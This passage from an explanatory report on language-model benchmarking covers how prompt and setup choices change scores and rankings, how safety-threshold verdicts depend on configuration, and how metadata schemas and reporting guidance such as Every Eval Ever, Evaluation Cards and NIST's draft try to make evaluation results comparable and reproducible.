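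A fixed setup can also put the same model at an unfair disadvantage every time, and when teams using it get the same result, their agreement will look like confirmation. People can tune models to the setup too, as they did for the Open LLM Leaderboard.

OLMES keeps the higher of each model's cloze and lettered scores, so the setup can differ between models. Gu and colleagues found that one OLMo model's lettered MMLU score stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens, while its cloze score was already improving. Llama-3-70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with the lettered format and only 69.0% with cloze.

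Extending that idea to the whole configuration means finding the best setup for each model. This suits a company building a product around one fixed prompt, because it can tailor the prompt to the model it chooses, even if that model needs an unusual prompt to do well.

When each model is scored with its best prompt, the result depends on how many prompts the evaluator tried. A developer may try hundreds for its own model and one for a competitor's. Luck also inflates the best score. If 240 prompts each had a true accuracy of 50%, and the evaluator tested each on a separate sample of 100 questions, the best would score about 64% on average. A fair comparison gives every model the same number of attempts and measures the winning prompt on new questions.

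Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argue for testing many wordings and choosing the summary to suit the purpose. They used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, checked the results by hand, and kept roughly 200 wordings per task. They then ran up to 16 open models on 100 samples per wording. To measure how well m wordings agree on the ranking of n models, they used Kendall's W, where R_i is the sum of model i's ranks and R̄ is the average of those sums:

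W = 12 Σ(R_i − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if every wording gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For example, if two wordings rank three models 1, 2, 3 and a third swaps the top two, the rank sums are 4, 5 and 9, and W is 0.78. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks.

For 15 of the 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues also found two wordings whose rankings mostly disagreed. This is less surprising given that they looked for the worst of the 19,900 pairs that 200 wordings form. The values of W are better evidence because they use all the wordings.

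The best and average scores can differ greatly. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place by their best wording, with 0.74, but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the best score to people building a specific application and the average to those developing a general model. For a platform with many uses, they propose a combined score:

combined = best × (1 − (best − average))

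For Falcon-7B this gives 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or 0.32. The formula penalises a model that does well only with the right wording.

The main difficulty with averaging is that nobody knows the true distribution of setups. Adding ten bad prompts to the list lowers the average of any model that handles them poorly, even if no user would write them. Strict scoring can also make models look more sensitive to prompts than they are. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on the reasoning tasks, and Hua and colleagues later found that a more flexible scorer removes much of the apparent sensitivity.

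A model can be tested on many wordings without running every question with every wording. For a smaller test of OpenAI's models, Mizrahi and colleagues drew a random wording for each question. One such pass costs no more than an ordinary run, and they repeated it 20 times for a better estimate. With agents, however, even a few repetitions may be too expensive.

| Policy | Question it answers |
|---|---|
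| One fixed setup | Which model does better under these stated conditions? |
| Best setup for each model | Which model can do more after equal effort to find a good setup? |
| Many setups | Which model does better for someone whose setup is unknown? |

The most practical main score for a public leaderboard comes from a fixed setup, because others can reproduce it. Running the top few models under several more setups would show whether their order depends on the setup. The most useful results to publish are how often each model leads and by how much, because a near-tie and a large change can produce the same number of reversals.

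### When a model passes a safety threshold in only some setups

Companies and regulators may use a benchmark score to decide whether a model is safe enough to release or buy, and that decision can depend on the setup. Li and colleagues illustrate this with thresholds of 50% and 70%. Mistral-7B scored between 37.3% and 69.5% on TruthfulQA across 48 configurations. It passed the 50% threshold in 24 of them and the 70% threshold in none.

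Passing in every setup doesn't always show that a model performs well. All three models passed a 50% threshold on ToxiGen in all 48 configurations, but their lowest score was 50.5%, and a model could pass by guessing.

Which setup should decide the comparison depends on what a high score means. On a test of dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, a low score is reassuring. The setup that gives the model its highest score matters most there, because people who want to misuse the model will look for it. On a test of truthfulness or bias, a high score is reassuring, but users will write varied prompts. The lowest score among realistic setups then matters most, since an average could hide a common way of asking that makes the model unreliable.

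An evaluator who finds a pass in one setup and a fail in another should read the failed answers before deciding which result to accept. If the scoring code failed to parse correct answers, the evaluator can fix the code and rescore them. If the model gave wrong answers to a normal prompt, the failure counts, no matter how many other prompts worked. The lowest of many scores is also partly due to bad luck, so it makes sense to rerun that setup on new questions.

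A safety rule should name the setups, harness version and scoring method in advance, because the rule won't work if the developer can choose the setup after seeing the results. Li and colleagues propose a disclosure card that gives the score, its range over a stated set of configurations, and how often the pass or fail verdict changes. They warn that a developer could still pick a flattering set of configurations, and say that someone else should control the card for official use.

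## What standard metadata records and what it can repair

Li and colleagues' disclosure card would be more useful if every evaluator filled in the same fields in the same format, because software could then compare the setups. Translation researchers have had a small standard of this kind since 2018, and evaluators of language models are now building larger ones.

### A signature for translation scores

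BLEU, a widely used translation metric, counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. The score depends on details such as how the program splits text into words and whether it ignores capitalization. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) found differences of up to 1.8 points between common configurations, mostly because researchers had processed the reference translations differently.

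Post wrote a program, sacreBLEU, that downloads standard test sets, splits the text itself and prints a short signature with each score. In version 2, a signature looks like this:

```
nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|version:2.0.0
```

The parts give the number of reference translations, how the program handles capitals, a setting for very short sentences, the rule for splitting text into words, how the program handles sequences without a match, and the program's version. If one paper reports 27.3 with `tok:13a` and another reports 28.1 with `tok:intl`, readers know that the splitting rule may explain the gap.

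The program that computes the score also writes the signature, so authors don't have to remember their settings. But the signature covers only the scoring, not the model that produced the translation, the temperature or the inference engine, all of which matter for language-model benchmarks.

### The Every Eval Ever schema, block by block

A metadata schema specifies which fields a record has, what they mean and which are required. Every Eval Ever combines a schema for run records with a public repository of them. The EvalEval Coalition, a research group, launched the project in February 2026, according to its *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*.

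Batzner and colleagues collected structured comments on the design from about 40 researchers and informal ones from about 110. They included a field if some framework or publication already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected others to be able to report it in future. Each run gets one JSON file with four blocks of information, and a fifth block is optional:

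| Block | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, whether the contributor ran the test or copied the score, and whether the evaluator also developed the model |
| Model and access | The model's name, and either the provider or the local inference engine with its version |
| Generation settings | Temperature, output limit, number of samples, stop texts |
| Results | The score, its uncertainty, the dataset and the meaning of the metric |
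| Individual items (optional) | Each prompt, answer, reference answer and score, with token counts, timing and errors |

The results block records whether a lower score is better, along with the score's number type and range. A score of 0.31 is good on a metric that counts toxic replies but poor on pass@1. The metric's name also distinguishes perplexity per word from perplexity per byte.

The block for individual items is a separate file with one line per item. The line for a question with a single reply has an output field, while the line for a conversation or an agent's attempt has a list of messages, including any tool calls. Each line can also contain the hash of the prompt and reference answer that researchers use to match items across runs.

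A record only has to include the schema version, an identifier, the record's creation time, the source, the harness, the model and the results. The generation settings and the test date are optional.

### LLaMA-65B's two scores as records

Here is a shortened record for LLaMA-65B's MMLU score of 63.7. It uses the published field names but leaves out some details, such as the address of the source.

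```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "mmlu/meta/llama-65b/1777852800",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1777852800",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "documentation",
    "source_organization_name": "Hugging Face",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "helm", "version": "unknown"},
  "model_info": {"id": "meta/llama-65b"},
  "evaluation_results": [{
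    "evaluation_name": "mmlu",
    "source_data": {"source_type": "url"},
    "metric_config": {"lower_is_better": false, "score_type": "continuous"},
    "score_details": {"score": 63.7},
    "generation_config": {"additional_details": {"num_fewshot": "5"}}
  }]
}
```

The source type `documentation` means the contributor copied the score from a publication. The relationship is `third_party` because Hugging Face tested a model that Meta developed. The long number is a time on 4 May 2026, given in seconds since 1970.

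The score of 48.8 gets its own file, which differs as follows:

| Information | HELM record | lm-eval-harness record |
|---|---|---|
| File name | A random identifier | Another random identifier |
| Harness | `helm` | `lm-eval-harness` |
| Harness version | `unknown` | The January 2023 version |
| Score | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| What the harness scored | The letter the model wrote | The probability of each full answer |

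The scoring method in the last row is the most likely reason for the gap, but the schema has no dedicated field for it. Contributors would have to add it under `additional_details`, where each may word it differently. If they leave it out, readers would have to look it up in the code for the harness and version named in the record.

The harness's version matters as much as its name. After EleutherAI rewrote the MMLU task, lm-eval-harness also gave LLaMA-65B a score of 63.7. If one record from before the rewrite and one from after it named the harness without its version, nothing in them would explain why the first score was 48.8 and the second 63.7.

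### From a log to the repository

Few people would type such records by hand, so Batzner and colleagues provide converters for lm-eval-harness, HELM and Inspect. Contributors have added others for public leaderboards. The lm-eval-harness converter, for example, combines `exact_match,none` and `exact_match_stderr,none` from a results file into one score with its standard error. It also copies the temperature and output limit, and can convert the logged samples if the user asks.

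Conversion involves some guesswork. An lm-eval-harness log often stores the model's loading options as a single string, which the converter has to split. HELM spreads its information over several files, and if the summary statistics file is missing, the converted record may have no scores.

If an lm-eval-harness sample has no numeric score, the converter enters 0 and marks the answer as wrong. An analyst who computes accuracy from those lines would therefore count missing scores as mistakes by the model.

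Before a record enters the repository, a program checks that the required fields are present and have values of the right type. It also warns about possible duplicates. A maintainer then reviews the submission and adds it.

Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because a stricter rule would exclude most existing results. If someone submitted a third LLaMA-65B score without naming the harness, the program would show a warning but accept the record. Anyone who needs to know the harness could filter that record out.

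The random identifiers serve a similar purpose by keeping runs separate even when their records look identical. Batzner and colleagues could instead have computed each identifier from the model, benchmark and settings, but then runs that differed only in an unrecorded setting would share one. If the harness were missing from both LLaMA-65B records, for example, they could get the same computed identifier, and a program might discard one of them as a duplicate.

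The disadvantage is that real duplicates also stay in the repository. If one contributor copies a score from a paper and another copies it from a leaderboard that cites the paper, an analyst may count one run twice. Batzner and colleagues leave analysts to remove duplicates, and plan to supply software for common cases.

Corrections also add a record instead of replacing one, since someone may already have based an analysis on the original.

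Contributors still disagree about what some fields mean. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, from July 2026, lists 79 open comments on version 0.2.2 of the schema. One is about whether two runs of the same model with different settings should share an `evaluation_id`. Another is about the harness name, which people who used no standard harness had filled in in many different ways. A third is a complaint that a leaderboard's overall average looks the same as a score on a single benchmark, so software can't reliably tell them apart.

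### What the repository contained in May 2026

By 4 May 2026 the repository held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 harnesses and reporting formats. The model and benchmark counts are somewhat inflated because the same model or benchmark can appear under several names. For example, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" has 610 results and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" has another 604. The list of models also includes "Human", with 545 results.

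About 71% of the results came from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and 12% from Hugging Face. The repository is therefore mainly a collection of scores that people had already published elsewhere, often without the settings. Batzner and colleagues measured how often contributors had filled in nine of the fields:

| Field | Average fill rate |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
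| Address of the source or dataset | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform (the provider) | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Output limit | 23% |
| Number of model parameters | 3% |
| Model licence | 3% |

These averages give each of the 31 formats equal weight, however many results it supplied. Suppose one format has 100 results that all name the provider and another has 9,900 that never do. The average over formats is 50%, but only 1% of the results name a provider. In the real data, the provider is missing or marked as unknown for about 99% of individual results, so the 27% reflects the variety of formats more than the chance of finding the provider for a given score.

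Some blank fields are harmless. A model that ran on the evaluator's own computer has no provider, and temperature has no effect under likelihood scoring. But a blank field doesn't show whether the setting was irrelevant, unknown or secret, so readers can't use the fill rates to tell good records from careless ones. A separate code for each case would fix this.

### Descriptions of data, tasks and benchmarks

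A run record covers one test of one model. Other formats describe what goes into a test or summarise what came out of many.

Croissant, introduced by Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues in 2024, describes a dataset's files and their fields in a form that machine-learning software can use to load the data. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) extends the approach to tasks defined on datasets. Both still need other software to run the model. The Entity-Matching mismatch in the HELM rerun came from a pandas update, so a precise description of the files would not have prevented it.

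BenchmarkCards describe what a benchmark measures, how its creators built it and how to interpret its results. The tool Auto-BenchmarkCards uses a language model to draft these cards from Unitxt's catalogue, Hugging Face pages and research papers, then checks the drafts for factual consistency.

Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, object to documenting each benchmark separately, because a reader choosing a model needs its results across benchmarks. They reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed the EvalCard, a short summary that covers one model. It lists the input types, output types and languages that the developer tested. For each benchmark, it gives the metric, the score and whether the prompt contained solved examples. It also has sections for safety tests and outside risk assessments.

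Filling in an EvalCard for a real model shows what its developer did not report. On the card for Qwen3-4B-Base, the metric is missing for six of the 11 benchmarks, and the safety section is empty. But the example cards have no separate fields for the harness version, temperature or provider, so even a complete EvalCard might not be enough to repeat a test.

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a separate project despite the similar name, joins run records from Every Eval Ever to Auto-BenchmarkCards and public information about models. Its software first matches different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4".

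The software then places every score in a hierarchy of up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite such as an index, a benchmark, a part of the benchmark and a metric. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" turns out to be about MATH-500, a smaller set of problems, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. Readers also see four signals for each score:

| Signal | What it shows |
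|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Which prompt and generation settings are missing |
| Completeness | How much of the documentation exists |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and known risks of the benchmark |
| Comparability | Differences in setup and score between reports |

Software can do different things with each of these formats:

| Format | What it describes | What software can do with it |
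|---|---|---|
| Unitxt recipe or lm-eval-harness task file | Data, prompt and metric | Run the test |
| Croissant | The files and fields of a dataset | Load the data |
| BenchmarkCards | One benchmark | Search and display the card |
| EvalCards | One model's results | Display the card |
| Every Eval Ever | One run | Check, filter and compare records |
| Evaluation Cards | Many runs, with their benchmarks and models | Flag gaps and disagreements |

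Someone who wants to repeat a test needs both the run record and a recipe or task file. The record identifies the harness and its version, and the task file for that version contains the prompt and scoring rule.

### What Evaluation Cards found

Ghosh and colleagues applied their signals to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, they checked whether a few basic settings were reported, mainly temperature, top-p sampling, the output limit, the prompt template and the use of reasoning. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developers' reports included 0.0% of these settings and the outsiders' included 16.6%.

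The difference may partly reflect how the data reached the repository. A developer could describe the temperature in the appendix of a long report, and the person who copied the score might not copy the setting. Even so, someone who searches the structured data won't find the temperature.

For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so most scores have no independent check. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Epoch AI's comparison of published GPQA-Diamond scores with its own was much more reassuring, but the 51.9% figure covers many benchmarks and includes results from different setups.

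The project's website, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, has newer but undated figures. It reports that 78% of 134,652 combinations leave at least one relevant setting undisclosed and that 21% of comparisons between parties diverge. The website counts different settings from the paper, so the drop from 96.5% to 78% doesn't show that reporting has improved.

### Scores on model pages

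Most people who choose an open model will look at its page on Hugging Face, not at a repository of JSON files. In February 2026 Hugging Face launched Community Evals, which shows scores on those pages. It uses two kinds of file:

| File | Where it is | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| `eval.yaml` | With the benchmark's dataset | Instructions for running the benchmark, in Inspect's format |
| A file in `.eval_results` | With the model | A score, the benchmark and the task |

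Anyone can propose a score for any model on Hugging Face, which displays it on the model's page and on the benchmark's leaderboard. A badge shows whether the score came from the model's author, came from someone else or has been independently verified.

Two people can use `eval.yaml` to run the same test, but a submitted score need not come from that file. A submission only has to include the benchmark, the task and the value, so one leaderboard can contain results from several configurations. In an example from the EvalEval Coalition, a GSM8K score of 96.8 has a date and the note "8-shot CoT" (eight solved examples with written reasoning), but not the harness, the temperature or the answer-extraction rule.

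The EvalEval Coalition's converter helps by adding a link from the score to the full Every Eval Ever record. It supports four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, GSM8K and HLE, a very difficult set of expert questions. Before submitting anything, it compares each score with those already on the model's page or awaiting approval:

| Result of the check | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `already_present` | The same score is there |
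| `score_conflict` | A different score is there for the same benchmark and task |
| `missing_hf_model` | Hugging Face has no page for the model |
| `ready` | The user can submit the score |

The check ignores the configuration. If the converter supported MMLU, it would report LLaMA-65B's scores of 63.7 and 48.8 as a conflict, although both are valid results from different harnesses. The user has to open the full records to see why they differ.

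Model authors can also reject submissions or hide results on their own pages, which lets them remove unflattering scores as well as mistakes and spam. A copy in Every Eval Ever would remain public.

### Does metadata make results reproducible?

Run records are most useful when two scores disagree. The harness field points to the cause of the LLaMA-65B gap, and the prompt hashes showed that the two HELM runs of Entity-Matching had tested different products. Without those fields, finding the cause takes an investigation like Hugging Face's in 2023.

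Records also let an analyst limit a comparison to results with the same harness, number of examples and temperature. But keeping only those that report all of Ghosh and colleagues' basic settings would remove 96.5% of results. The remaining results would not be a fair sample, because they would include almost none of the developers' own reports.

Stored answers to individual items have further uses, because researchers can study them without running the models again. Batzner and colleagues used them to estimate how hard each question is. In their model, the chance that a language model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is:

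P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. They fitted this formula to 69 models on GPQA-Diamond, 46 on Wordle Arena (a word game) and 55 on JudgeBench (a test of judge models), and found that the Wordle items were generally harder. But they fitted each dataset separately, so a difficulty of 1 may not mean the same on different tests. The comparison would be stronger if the same models had taken all three.

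Even when every metadata field is filled in, a second team may get a different score. Two records could list the same temperature, top-p, output limit, prompt template and reasoning mode even though one harness compared answer letters and the other compared full answers. That difference alone changed Mistral-7B's MMLU score by 10 points. These settings also omit the pandas version, which changed Entity-Matching.

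A schema also cannot recover information that nobody saved. The converted records included Pythia's empty answers from the old HELM results, but not which provider had run the model. Batzner and colleagues had to identify the provider from HELM's lower-level files and source code. If Stanford had published only the scores, the cause of the empty answers would probably have stayed unknown.

The validation program checks only the form of a record, so it would pass one in which a contributor typed 73.6 instead of 63.7. A link to the source lets a reader catch the error, and a file of individual answers lets them recompute the score. For a hosted model, even that file shows only what the contributor says the model wrote. An independent run is the strongest check, but few scores have one.

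Selective reporting is harder to detect, because every published field can be accurate. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts and submits a record for only the best one. The record may give the prompt, harness, temperature and score correctly, and a second team may reproduce the result. Readers would still not know about the 19 lower scores. Random identifiers don't help, because only sequential ones could reveal a gap.

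Registering the planned setup before the test would make such omissions visible. A weaker option is for evaluators to publish a log of everything they tried. Every Eval Ever can store all 20 runs, but its schema does not require the developer to submit them.

### Who has a reason to fill in the fields

Entering metadata takes time and mostly benefits other people. Ghosh and colleagues say this is why earlier forms and checklists did not spread, because each one asked evaluators to re-enter information they had already recorded in another document. The team therefore fills in its cards automatically from existing sources as far as possible.

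Every Eval Ever offers contributors converters that reduce the work, visibility for benchmark creators, and the chance to co-author a paper if they contribute substantially. Organisations that submit through their own Hugging Face account get a verified mark next to their results.

Evaluation Cards show what information is missing, which puts some pressure on developers to publish their settings. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the project never estimates a missing value, shows undisclosed fields next to disclosed ones, and keeps developers' results separate from outsiders' results.

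This pressure is mild, because a score with blank fields still appears and counts in comparisons. A company whose good result depends on an unusual setup may gain more than it loses by not disclosing that setup. A leaderboard that required a harness version and a full command with each score would give developers a stronger reason to disclose them, but it would start with far fewer entries.

There are early signs of adoption beyond the coalition's own projects. A proposal from Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, would use the Every Eval Ever schema for evaluation results and put Drupal's extra information in the `additional_details` fields. IBM is taking part in Every Eval Ever, and IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* names lower costs and better transparency as goals. But most of the results in the repository are copies of published scores, so its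 size is weak evidence of how many developers have changed the way they report results.

### Official guidance

Governments have begun to recommend similar records. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a draft called *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and preliminary. They cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST asked for public comments until 31 March.

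A group of government institutes from ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the European Union, completed its own guidance in July. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the NIST draft and is meant for outside evaluators. It tells them to:

- record the model version, provider, commit hash of the code, prompt templates, and generation and scoring settings
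- keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and of any judge model's work
- label each log as a debugging, development or final run
- document every change to the setup and its effect on the results
- investigate large differences from published scores, which may reveal a badly configured provider

The advice on logs and labels goes further than most run records and directly addresses selective reporting. If an evaluator published all the labelled logs, readers could see how many setups the evaluator tried before the final one. Under the guidance, evaluators should keep these logs but don't have to publish them all.

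It also recommends tuning the prompt on one part of the benchmark and computing the final score on another, and suggests starting with 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. On GPQA-Diamond, this would leave only about 40 to 60 questions for the final score, so a model that gets 77% right would have a standard error of roughly 6 points. The guidance notes that the right split depends on the number of items. For a small benchmark, tuning on a different set of similar questions would be better.

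Evaluators may have reason to leave some metadata fields blank. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada advises them to state their purpose, methods, model configuration and uncertainty, but to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. For example, an evaluator could mark a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon as withheld, and still disclose the harness, version and number of attempts.

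None of this guidance requires a company to publish a run record. The European Union comes closer, because the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires reproducible model evaluations, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out. The code applies to companies that sign it, and a regulator with access to private files may be able to reproduce an evaluation that the public cannot.

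The network does not specify which items an evaluator with little time or money should record first. Such an evaluator could sensibly start with the settings that a harness can save automatically, because they take no extra work and don't rely on memory. Someone has to write down the provider, any custom code and the number of discarded runs by hand.
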